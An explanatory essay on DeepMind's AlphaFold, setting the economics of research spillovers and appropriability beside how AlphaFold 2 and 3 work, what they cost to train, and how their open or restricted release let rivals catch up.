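# AlphaFold and whether scientific breakthroughs give AI companies a commercial advantage

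## The question and the background it needs

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, developed AlphaFold, an artificial intelligence system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. On 9 October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced in *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) that Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's chief executive, and John Jumper, a senior researcher there, would share half of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction". The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs new proteins.

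Nearly two years earlier, in November 2022, a much smaller company, OpenAI, had released ChatGPT, the first chatbot with mass appeal. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free "research preview" and asked users to report its mistakes. The company had no scientific prize comparable to a Nobel, and it had not invented the Transformer, the neural-network architecture ChatGPT uses, which researchers at Google published in 2017.

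The Nobel came after ChatGPT, but it honoured work from 2020, so DeepMind had its breakthrough two years before OpenAI's launch. The question is whether that breakthrough helped, and more generally whether scientific breakthroughs help a company win in frontier AI, the business of building and selling the most capable general-purpose models. The contrast between the two companies suggests that they do not, but this is weak evidence. Nobody can observe a Google that never built AlphaFold, and Google may have been late with chatbots for unrelated reasons. It is more useful to list the ways a breakthrough could help a company commercially and look for evidence of each.

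### Proteins and the problem of their shape

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. They drive reactions, carry signals as hormones, fight infection as antibodies and form tissue. Each is a chain of a few dozen to several thousand amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which the Academy calls "decisive for the protein's function". An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction because the molecule it acts on fits a pocket in its surface. Many drugs work by lodging in such a pocket and blocking it, which is why drug companies care about protein shapes.

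Finding a single protein's structure by experiment can take months or years. In X-ray crystallography, researchers purify the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays through the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Some proteins never form a usable crystal. Nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy doesn't need one, because researchers infer the structure from how atomic nuclei respond in a strong magnetic field, but it works best on small proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reported that, after decades of this work, experimental structures covered 17% of the residues (the individual amino acids in the chains) in human proteins.

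Amino acid sequences are far easier to obtain, and researchers have identified some 200 million proteins. Since the 1970s they had therefore tried to compute the shape from the sequence, a task known as protein structure prediction. Since 1994 they have tested their methods in CASP, a blind contest, held every two years, that compares predicted structures with unpublished experimental ones. According to the review *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy crept up from the mid-1990s until 2016, while the difficult proteins stayed out of reach. DeepMind then built three main versions of AlphaFold:

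- 2018: AlphaFold, DeepMind's entry in that year's CASP, which *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* calls an "anomalous leap".
- 2020: AlphaFold 2, which dominated the next CASP and which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, later described in full.
- 2024: AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs.

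John Moult, a co-founder of the prediction contest CASP, said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction. The phrase applies to the contest's benchmark. Many proteins switch among several shapes as they work, and Randolph notes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind. A predicted shape therefore gives a drug company a good starting point for an experiment, but it is still a long way from a drug, which limits what anyone will pay for it.

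### Who is who

Six organisations come up repeatedly, and some of them own others.

- DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded this laboratory in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014.
- Google Brain: Google's own AI research group, which started in California in 2011 and stayed separate from DeepMind until April 2023, when Google merged the two as Google DeepMind under Hassabis.
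- Alphabet: the parent company that Google's founders set up in 2015. It owns Google, and through Google it owns Google DeepMind.
- Isomorphic Labs: a drug-discovery company, also part of Alphabet, that DeepMind launched in 2021 to build on AlphaFold.
- OpenAI: the maker of ChatGPT. It began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit and later took large investments from Microsoft.
- Anthropic: the maker of the Claude models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind to join it.

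### What counts as a commercial advantage

A company has a commercial advantage when it holds a lead over its rivals that someone can measure and that lasts. A few good weeks after a launch are not enough. In frontier AI there are four things to measure:

- Users: how many people and businesses regularly use the company's models.
- Revenue: how much those customers pay.
- Cost: what the company spends to train a model of a given quality and to answer requests with it.
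- Model quality: how well the models do on shared tests and in side-by-side comparisons.

A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A free chatbot may attract users and lose money on each one, and the model with the best test scores may sell poorly.

AlphaFold's own popularity does not meet the definition. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences counted more than two million users of AlphaFold 2 in 190 countries, but they are using a free research tool. They matter to the competition in frontier AI only if they bring Google income or later choose its general-purpose models. The Nobel Prize money does not count either, because Hassabis and Jumper's half, 5.5 million Swedish kronor, went to them and not to their employer.

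Google had search revenue, data centres and its own AI chips, called TPUs, before AlphaFold 2 existed. Any of these could put Google ahead without AlphaFold 2, so a lead is evidence of the breakthrough's value only if something connects the two.

### Who profits from new knowledge

Economists have studied the general form of this problem since the 1950s. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. Basic research is study with no specific application in mind, and Nelson observed that successful projects "very often have practical value in many fields" (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, *Back to Basics*, 2019). Much of that value goes to people or projects other than the one that paid for the research or produced it. The usual name for such a benefit is a spillover.

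A company with many lines of business has a better chance of benefiting from the spillovers of its own research. Nelson's example was Du Pont, which let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore a new class of polymers with no product in view, because almost any advance in chemistry was likely to be useful to a chemical company. The work led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues found a matching pattern among French firms from 2000 to 2006, where those with a wider range of activities devoted a larger share of their research to basic research. But they also estimated that firms did not take into account 68% of the spillovers from basic research to other industries when deciding what to fund. That figure comes from an economic model fitted to the French data, not from a study of AI, but it gives an idea of how much of the benefit can escape. Arora and Belenzon found that the American companies that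 invested in science were large, diversified and in concentrated industries, a description that fits Google well.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives the standard account of why private companies do too little research. Research produces information, which is hard to sell because a buyer cannot tell what it is worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. (A blind contest such as CASP helps, since an entrant can prove that a method works before handing it over.) Any buyer can also copy the information and end the seller's monopoly. Using it in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Because of these problems and the risk that a project finds nothing, companies invest less in research than would be best for society. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research,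 whose output serves only as an input to further invention. A predicted protein structure is close to this kind of output.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) looked back on both articles and corrected his earlier assumptions that basic research proceeds with little interest in practical use and that nobody could patent its findings. Much science aims both to understand something and to solve a practical problem, and a good deal of it is patentable. Both corrections apply to AlphaFold. DeepMind picked a problem with obvious medical uses, and it could have chosen not to publish the solution.

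Appropriability is the extent to which the maker of an innovation, rather than imitators or users, can keep the profit from it. For example, suppose a laboratory spends $50 million on a method that saves each of 100 drug companies $10 million, or $1 billion in all. With perfect legal protection, the laboratory could charge each company almost $10 million and keep nearly all of that value. If any company could build its own copy for $1 million, none would pay more than that for a licence, so the laboratory would collect at most $100 million, a tenth of the value. If the laboratory published the method with working code, it would collect nothing and lose the $50 million it spent, while the drug companies would still save $1 billion.

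Whether a breakthrough gives a company a commercial advantage depends on more than the price it charges. ChatGPT was free at launch, but OpenAI kept the model on its own systems, so people could use it but not copy it. DeepMind, by contrast, gave away AlphaFold 2's code as well as its predictions.

David Teece's 1986 article "Profiting from Technological Innovation" addressed where the rest of the money goes. In a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, he pointed out that an invention almost never earns anything by itself. It needs complementary assets such as manufacturing, distribution, a sales force and after-sales service. When the invention is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to whoever owns those assets. In the example, suppose each drug company must rent computing power to run the published method, and a cloud provider makes $2 million of profit on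 each. The provider earns $200 million from a discovery it had no part in. If one parent company owns both the laboratory and the cloud business, giving the method away starts to look commercially sensible, at least until rival clouds offer to run it too.

Teece's opening case involves another company with a Nobel laureate on its staff. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British music and electronics firm EMI, developed the CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. EMI brought it to the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* (2004) attributes this to EMI's inexperience with medical equipment, its decision to build a full manufacturing operation in the world's most competitive market instead of finding a local partner, and American patents that gave it less protection than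 it had hoped. In 1979, when EMI had already lost the lead, Hounsfield received half of the Nobel Prize in medicine, as the Nobel Foundation's page *Godfrey N. Hounsfield* records. EMI failed in the market that its own invention had created, whereas AlphaFold would have to help Google sell chatbots, a product in a different field.

Teece adds that complementary assets matter little while companies are still competing over what a new product should look like, but matter a great deal once a dominant design emerges and competition moves to price and scale. Chatbots were at the early stage in November 2022. OpenAI had no search engine or phone operating system to reach people with, and it trained ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Google had its own distribution and its own chips. On Teece's account, those assets would have helped Google little in 2022 and should have helped it more in the years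 that followed.

### Four routes from a result to an advantage

A company with a result like AlphaFold can sell it, reuse its methods, keep its people, or benefit from the reputation it brings.

Selling is the most direct way to gain a commercial advantage from a breakthrough, and the most exposed to weak appropriability, meaning that others may capture much of the breakthrough's value. The company might charge for predictions, license the software or, as Isomorphic Labs is trying to do, use the technology to design drugs. This income is easy to count. But the advantage would come first in the drug business, and would help the frontier AI business only by giving more money to a parent company that already has plenty.

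Reusing the methods helps if a technique or a piece of engineering from the protein work turns out to improve a language model, the kind of neural network, trained to predict text, that underlies chatbots. Du Pont made a similar bet on Carothers. The reused part gives a company a lead only if its rivals lack it. OpenAI could read the AlphaFold 2 paper as easily as Google's chatbot engineers could, but it could not get from the paper what Teece calls tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can demonstrate but have not written down.

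The researchers hold that know-how, so keeping them is a separate route to commercial advantage. A team that has learned to take a hard problem from first attempt to working system may do it again on another problem. The benefit lasts only as long as the people stay, and Arrow listed the movement of staff between firms among the ways information spreads.

The reputation gained from a breakthrough is, in Arrow's terms, unusually easy to hold on to, because competitors can copy a published method and hire its inventors but cannot claim to have done the work first. Its commercial value is less certain. It might matter a good deal to a young scientist with offers from two AI laboratories, but a business choosing a chatbot to answer customer complaints has little reason to care about protein folding.

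## How AlphaFold works and what it took to build

What Google could sell, reuse or keep from AlphaFold depends on what went into it. Some parts of the system are specific to proteins, while others would work in almost any neural network. Much of the data came from outside DeepMind, as did the test that showed the system worked.

### The score and the results

CASP's main measure of accuracy is the global distance test, or GDT, which runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay a predicted structure over the experimental one and compare the position of one carbon atom in each residue. The score is the average of the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 96% and 100% of these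 atoms within the four distances would score 84.

As a rough guide, a score of 70 means that a prediction has the correct overall shape, 90 that it has the correct atomic detail, and above 95 that it is as accurate as experiments, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021). DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites Moult's informal threshold of around 90 for predictions to be competitive with experimental results.

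The hardest targets in the contest have no detectable relative among the known structures, so entrants have no template to work from. The best median score on these targets was about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold reached 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87.0 in 2020. Across all targets, AlphaFold's median was 68.5 and AlphaFold 2's was 92.4.

AlphaFold's lead over the other entrants also grew. CASP ranks groups by adding up z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average entry for the same target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports totals of 52.8 for AlphaFold and 36.6 for the runner-up on the hardest targets of 2018, and 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up in 2020. The totals cover different sets of targets, but AlphaFold's score rose from about 1.4 times the runner-up's to about 2.6 times. The runner-up in 2020, according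 to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, was the group of David Baker, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper.

Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, versus 2.8 for the next best method, after leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The accuracy largely held up outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data.

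Some assessors could hardly believe AlphaFold 2's results. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew the entry only as group 427, Nick Grishin said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, the meeting led one research group to submit an extra target, a membrane receptor from a single-celled organism. AlphaFold 2's model of it scored around 80, and the next best models around 55.

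AlphaFold 2 failed on some proteins, scoring below 70 on five of roughly 100 targets. Three of the five were parts of larger complexes, but DeepMind had trained the system on individual proteins. The experimental structures for the other two came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which may itself have been less accurate.

### From a sequence to a shape

The first AlphaFold worked in two stages. Senior and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict the distance between each pair of residues, then used a separate procedure to adjust a model of the chain to fit those distances as closely as possible. The network had 21 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from roughly 29,000 proteins, according to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. Other leading groups used similar designs. A common weakness was that distances predicted one pair at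 a time could contradict each other.

DeepMind dropped this design in AlphaFold 2, which outputs atom positions directly. DeepMind trained all the stages together, so errors in the final positions led to corrections throughout the network.

A prediction starts with standard software searching databases for sequences from other organisms that are similar to the target protein's. The software lines them up in a grid, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless a matching mutation occurs in the other, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together in the fold. For the search, DeepMind used a custom-made public database of 2.2 billion sequences, which several other CASP teams also used. If the structure of a related protein is known, AlphaFold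 2 can also use it as a template.

The alignment then passes through the Evoformer, a stack of 48 processing blocks that maintains two tables. One has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, like the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of residues, so a protein of 300 residues needs 90,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers describing how the two residues relate.

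In each block, the network uses patterns in the alignment to update the pair table, and uses the pair table to guide how it processes the alignment. It does much of this through attention, the central operation of the Transformer, which calculates how much information each item should take from every other item. Attention suits proteins because residues far apart in the chain can end up side by side when the protein folds.

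The Evoformer's most distinctive operation works on triangles. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 ångströms apart, A and C can be at most 11 ångströms apart in any three-dimensional structure. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and repeats this for every possible B. One version of the operation uses attention, and another uses multiplication, which takes less computation.

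The network does not force the entries to follow this rule. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper before publication, sees a general lesson in this design. Many researchers, including his group, had tried to impose the geometry as a mathematical constraint. DeepMind instead arranged the flow of information so that the network could learn the geometry easily.

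A second component, the structure module, converts the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a rigid triangle of backbone atoms that can move and rotate independently. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. Over eight rounds, the module repositions them using a form of attention called invariant point attention. The module generates a set of points around each residue, and residues whose points are close together exchange more information. Only the distances between points matter, so the result does not depend on the protein's orientation.

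The chain can break during these rounds, which lets the module correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs the chemical bonds. This makes the structure more realistic but no more accurate by CASP's measure.

The whole network then runs again with its own output as an additional input, which DeepMind calls recycling. Over four passes, a protein goes through 192 Evoformer blocks. Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape after each block. For the protein LmrP, the network found the final structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it kept rearranging parts of the structure until nearly the end.

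Along with the shape, AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score predicts how closely the distances around that residue will match the experimental structure. Across 10,795 protein chains, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.76. Biologists can therefore see which parts of a predicted structure to trust before spending money on an experiment.

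### How DeepMind trained it

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. AlphaFold 2's main loss is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. A frame is the position and orientation of one residue. Leaving out minor constants, the formula is:

$$\text{FAPE} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{frames}}N_{\text{atoms}}}\sum_{k}\sum_{i}\min\left(d_{\max},\ \left\lVert T_k^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i - (T_k^{\text{true}})^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{true}}\right\rVert\right)$$

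Here **x**ᵢ is the predicted position of atom *i*, and *T*ₖ is the predicted frame of residue *k*, so *T*ₖ⁻¹**x**ᵢ is the atom's position measured from that residue. The terms marked "true" come from the experimental structure, and *d*ₘₐₓ is a cap on the error.

FAPE lines up the predicted and experimental structures by the position and orientation of one residue, then measures how far each predicted atom is from its experimental position. It repeats this for every residue and averages the errors, capping each one so that a few huge errors don't dominate.

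For example, suppose a protein has two equal halves, and the network predicts each half perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong. Seen from any residue, every atom in the same half is in the right place, so half of the terms in the sum are zero, and the penalty for the wrong angle is limited. FAPE also penalises mirror images, which have all the right distances between atoms but, seen from any residue, have atoms on the wrong side. FAPE has since become the standard loss of its kind, according to *Flow Autoencoders are Effective Protein Tokenizers* (2025).

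The training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which structural biologists have contributed for decades. In 2020 it held around 170,000 structures, a small dataset for machine learning, and many were near-duplicates. DeepMind used two methods to get more out of this limited data.

First, the team trained the network on its own predictions, a technique called self-distillation. An initial model predicted structures for 355,993 sequences with no known structure. The team kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new model from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from them and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. To stop the new model from reproducing the old one's answers, the team gave it less information, for example a shortened alignment or only part of the protein.

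DeepMind also hid some entries in the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, which taught it how proteins evolve without requiring any structures. BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, learns from text in a similar way.

### Which parts mattered

To measure what each component contributed, Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, in which they removed a component and compared the results with the full system. They concluded that many different mechanisms contributed to the accuracy. The paper and AlQuraishi's reading of it support the following findings:

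- Sequence databases: AlphaFold 2 used two large collections of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. Removing one cost 0.4 GDT points on average and removing the other cost 0.7, but removing both cost 6.1. Most targets barely changed, while a few changed by more than 20 points.
- Alignment depth: accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. Beyond about 100, more sequences helped only slightly.
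- Triangle updates: either version alone gave highly accurate structures, and the two together did better.
- Invariant point attention: removing it made little difference as long as recycling stayed, but removing both caused a considerable drop.
- Self-distillation: it improved accuracy considerably, although the network was already highly accurate without it.
- Filling in hidden entries: this helped most for proteins with few known relatives.
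- Averaging over repeated runs: DeepMind did this in the contest, at eight times the computing cost, and later found that it added almost nothing.

The evidence on recycling is less clear. AlQuraishi writes that removing it alone hardly affects performance, but DeepMind's researchers write in the AlphaFold paper that it contributes "markedly" to accuracy. Their account is more authoritative because they ran the experiments.

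It was hard to tell from outside what made AlphaFold 2 work. Invariant point attention had drawn much of the interest before the paper came out, but the results showed that it mattered little by itself, which shocked AlQuraishi. He judged that the system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid research papers. A competitor who copied only invariant point attention would have gained little, at least until DeepMind published the code.

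### What AlphaFold 3 changed

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) extended the method from proteins to almost every kind of molecule that interacts with them. They replaced the Evoformer with a simpler component, the Pairformer, which mainly processes the pair table. Only four blocks process the alignment, according to *Analysing protein complexes in plant science*.

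They also replaced the structure module, which contained some of AlphaFold 2's most specialised geometry, with a diffusion model, a more general method used in many image generators. During training, the developers add random noise to the positions of the atoms, and the network learns to remove it. To make a prediction, the network starts from random positions and removes noise step by step until a structure emerges. The main benefit, according to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*, is that the network works with individual atoms and no longer needs a frame for each amino acid, so it can handle a drug molecule that has no amino acids.

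The organisers of the 2024 contest found that accuracy on single proteins had barely changed since 2022, probably because most predictions already matched experiments as closely as experimental error allows (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Overall, they called AlphaFold 3 a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2.

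Other problems in that contest remained far from solved, and proteins that change shape were among the worst. Ten targets, not all of them proteins, had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those included an accurate structure of a previously unknown shape. Hassabis described what AlphaFold 2 predicted as a "static snapshot". The training data contribute to this, because crystallography captures a protein in whatever shape it takes in a crystal. Antibodies were also difficult, because an antibody and its target do not share the evolutionary history that makes alignments useful.

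The results on drug molecules matter most for anyone hoping to sell the technology. AlphaFold 3 beat every group in the contest at predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, with a median error of just over 1 ångström. The organisers suggest chemists would want an error below 1 ångström, so roughly half of the predictions met that standard. The cases were also fairly easy, involving well-studied proteins and often familiar chemical fragments.

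Entrants did much worse at predicting binding affinity, which is how tightly a candidate drug attaches to its target. The rank correlation with experiment was only 0.42 (Kendall's tau, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). Given two compounds, a method with that score picks the stronger binder about 71% of the time. The results did not improve when the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures for a second attempt, so even a perfect structure predictor would not have solved this part of drug design. Isomorphic Labs has since built a proprietary system, IsoDDE, to work on it.

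### Chips, days and people

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores, according to the Nature paper by Jumper and colleagues. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* lists two cores per chip, so DeepMind used 64 chips. DeepMind's announcement mentioned 16 TPUs, but these had eight cores each, which also makes 128 cores. VentureBeat's *DeepMind claims its AI can predict how proteins will fold* reported 128 TPUs rather than 128 cores.

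The first stage of training took about a week, and a second stage on longer stretches of protein took about four more days. At peak, each chip can perform 123 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of that, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts typical utilisation at 30–50%. At 40%, the estimate for one training run is:

64 chips × 123 × 10¹² operations per second × 950,400 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

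The range from 30% to 50% gives 2.2 to 3.7 × 10²¹. Anyone who mistakes the cores for chips will get twice as much.

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from the same year and a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. Training GPT-3 therefore took roughly 100 times as much computation as one AlphaFold 2 training run.

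DeepMind trained six models, an initial one for self-distillation and then five final ones. If each took the full 11 days, the total would be about 1.8 × 10²² operations, and GPT-3's training would still have used more than 17 times as many. Neither total includes failed experiments, which could have used far more computation than the final training.

DeepMind described the computing power it used for AlphaFold 2 as "relatively modest". *FastFold* (2022) showed that outsiders could cut the training time to 67 hours with up to 512 graphics processors. So Google's huge supply of chips, an important asset in frontier AI, was not what set the finished AlphaFold 2 apart, though it may have let the team try more ideas during development.

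Skilled people were harder to find. By its own count, DeepMind had worked on AlphaFold for four years by November 2020, and the Nature paper lists 34 authors, nearly all of them at the company. AlQuraishi estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six years to reach the same point. He found that DeepMind had solved its problems with careful software engineering rather than the brute computing force he had expected. He thought universities would find this engineering the hardest part to match, because they lack professional engineers more than they lack computers.

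### Why this problem was tractable

Sorting the ingredients by how far they apply outside biology shows what DeepMind could hope to use again.

| Ingredient | What it contributed | Useful outside biology? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | About 170,000 known structures | No |
| Alignments of related sequences | Clues about which residues touch | No |
| Triangle updates, residue frames and FAPE | Three-dimensional geometry | Rarely |
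| CASP | An independent blind test with a clear score | No |
| Attention | Links between distant parts of the input | Yes |
| Filling in hidden entries | Learning from unlabelled data | Yes |
| Self-distillation | More training examples | Yes |
| Confidence scores | A warning when a prediction may be wrong | Yes |
| Software engineering | Efficient training and many parts that work together | Yes |

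Most of the general techniques in AlphaFold 2 were not new. Attention and training a model to predict hidden entries both came from published research on language. DeepMind's own inventions for AlphaFold 2 were mostly specific to molecules. The main advantage that was both scarce and useful elsewhere was DeepMind's engineering skill.

DeepMind also chose the problem well. In an interview with James Manyika, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis names three things he looks for in a problem: a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear objective. Protein structure prediction had all three. An average protein could in theory take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions in the board game Go, which DeepMind's AlphaGo had mastered in 2016. The Protein Data Bank supplied the data, and the objective was to predict structures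 that matched experimental results.

Work on RNA, a molecule related to DNA, suggests how much the data mattered. RNA also folds into complex shapes, and researchers have used the same kinds of neural network to predict them. But in the 2024 contest, those networks did no better than traditional methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the shortage of known RNA structures, although RNA may also be a harder problem. The Protein Data Bank gained only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

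A chatbot meets some of Hassabis's conditions, since the web has plenty of text and predicting the next word is a clear training objective. But predicting text well is not enough to make a product that people want to use. Two people who ask the same question may want different answers, and there may be no single correct one. Companies can pay people to rate responses, but the ratings depend on who gives them and what they notice. Even a high average rating does not show whether users will return or pay.

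With AlphaFold, DeepMind could work out of public view for years and then let independent judges decide whether it had succeeded. Moult told Randolph that the company wanted a problem where it could "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves" that it had succeeded. Google could not have used a comparable contest in 2022 to find out whether a chatbot was ready. It would have had to release one and see what people did with it, as OpenAI did.

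## Who gained from AlphaFold's open release

After the 2020 contest showed that AlphaFold 2 worked, DeepMind had to decide who could use it and what, if anything, to charge. The model was valuable, since solving one protein structure by experiment can cost $100,000 or more, according to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026). But DeepMind gave it away. When the company tried to keep more control over AlphaFold 3 in 2024, other groups built close substitutes within months.

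### Free code and 200 million free structures

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and change the software, even for profit. The licence for the weights (the trained parameters) prohibited commercial use. Without the weights, a user would have to retrain the system.

In early 2022 DeepMind moved the AlphaFold 2 weights to a licence that allows commercial use if users credit the source. Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, a copy of the project's files, shows the old and new wording. A drug company could then run the model on its own computers, with sequences it wanted to keep secret, without paying Google. The main thing DeepMind held back was the training code, which mattered to anyone who wanted to build a modified version.

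Many biologists never run AlphaFold's code because they can look up its predictions in a free database. DeepMind published the database with EMBL-EBI, a public institute that hosts many of the world's biological databases. According to Hill and Stein, the first release held 365,000 structures, including almost all human proteins. DeepMind added 560,000 more in December 2021 and expanded the database to over 200 million in July 2022. DeepMind left out viral proteins for safety reasons, and it also left out very short and very long chains.

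DeepMind first considered a more modest option, a server that would predict structures on request. Groups in this field had run such servers for decades. A scientist submitted a sequence and got a structure back, sometimes days later. In an interview with Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis recalls a 2021 meeting about building the server. During the meeting, he worked out on his phone how long it would take to fold everything. At ten seconds per protein, 200 million proteins would take one machine about 63 years, so about 63 machines could finish in a year. Hassabis concluded that this would probably be less work than building the server.

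Open release also got the results to users sooner, because anyone can use a database at once. By contrast, a new laboratory method such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR may take ten years to become standard because each laboratory has to learn it, Demis Hassabis said at a Royal Society event in June 2026 (*AI and science with Demis Hassabis*).

A server that ran predictions on request would have given DeepMind a way to charge. DeepMind could have set a price per prediction, or charged companies while giving universities free access. It gave up that option for nearly every known protein by releasing the predicted structures as a public download.

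### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

In May 2024, however, DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code. Scientists could use the system only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day. The website accepted only certain small molecules, so nobody could use it to test a newly designed drug, even though one of the paper's main claims was that AlphaFold 3 could predict how drugs attach to proteins.

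Within a week, a group of researchers sent *Nature* a letter of protest. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), the researchers complained of "capabilities that remain locked behind the doors of the parent company". *Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes makes exceptions to its code-sharing policy, for instance over biosecurity, and that DeepMind had supplied pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms. The protesters said turning this into a working program would take months.

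Some critics objected more to *Nature* publishing the paper without the code than to DeepMind withholding it. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, argued that DeepMind should have posted the work as a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to share the code. Readers take publication in *Nature* as a sign that other scientists have checked the work, and DeepMind was getting that endorsement without letting them check all of it.

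DeepMind had a commercial reason for the limits, since its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that the company at first said the website struck the right balance between helping research and protecting commercial interests. After the protest, DeepMind quickly promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024.

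The new terms still kept drug companies out. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to apply. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told colleagues to expect approval in two or three days. The restriction also covers the output, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) explains, so a company cannot get around it by asking a university to run the predictions.

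### How long the lead lasted

By the time DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code, several companies already had open tools based on the paper, as Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024) notes. The main rivals to both versions are:

| Model | Maker | Public release | AlphaFold version it followed | Accuracy compared with that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | David Baker's group, University of Washington | July 2021 | 2 | Lower, but well above older methods |
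| OpenFold | Consortium led by AlQuraishi's group at Columbia | Weights in mid-2022 | 2 | About equal |
| ESMFold | Meta | November 2022 | 2 | Lower, but much faster |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a start-up | September 2024 | 3 | About equal |
| Protenix | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok | Late 2024 | 3 | About equal |
| Boltz-1 | Researchers at MIT | November 2024 | 3 | About equal |
| OpenFold3 | The OpenFold consortium | Preview in October 2025 | 3 | Lower on some tasks in the preview |

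These comparisons come largely from the rivals' own tests, so "about equal" is approximate.

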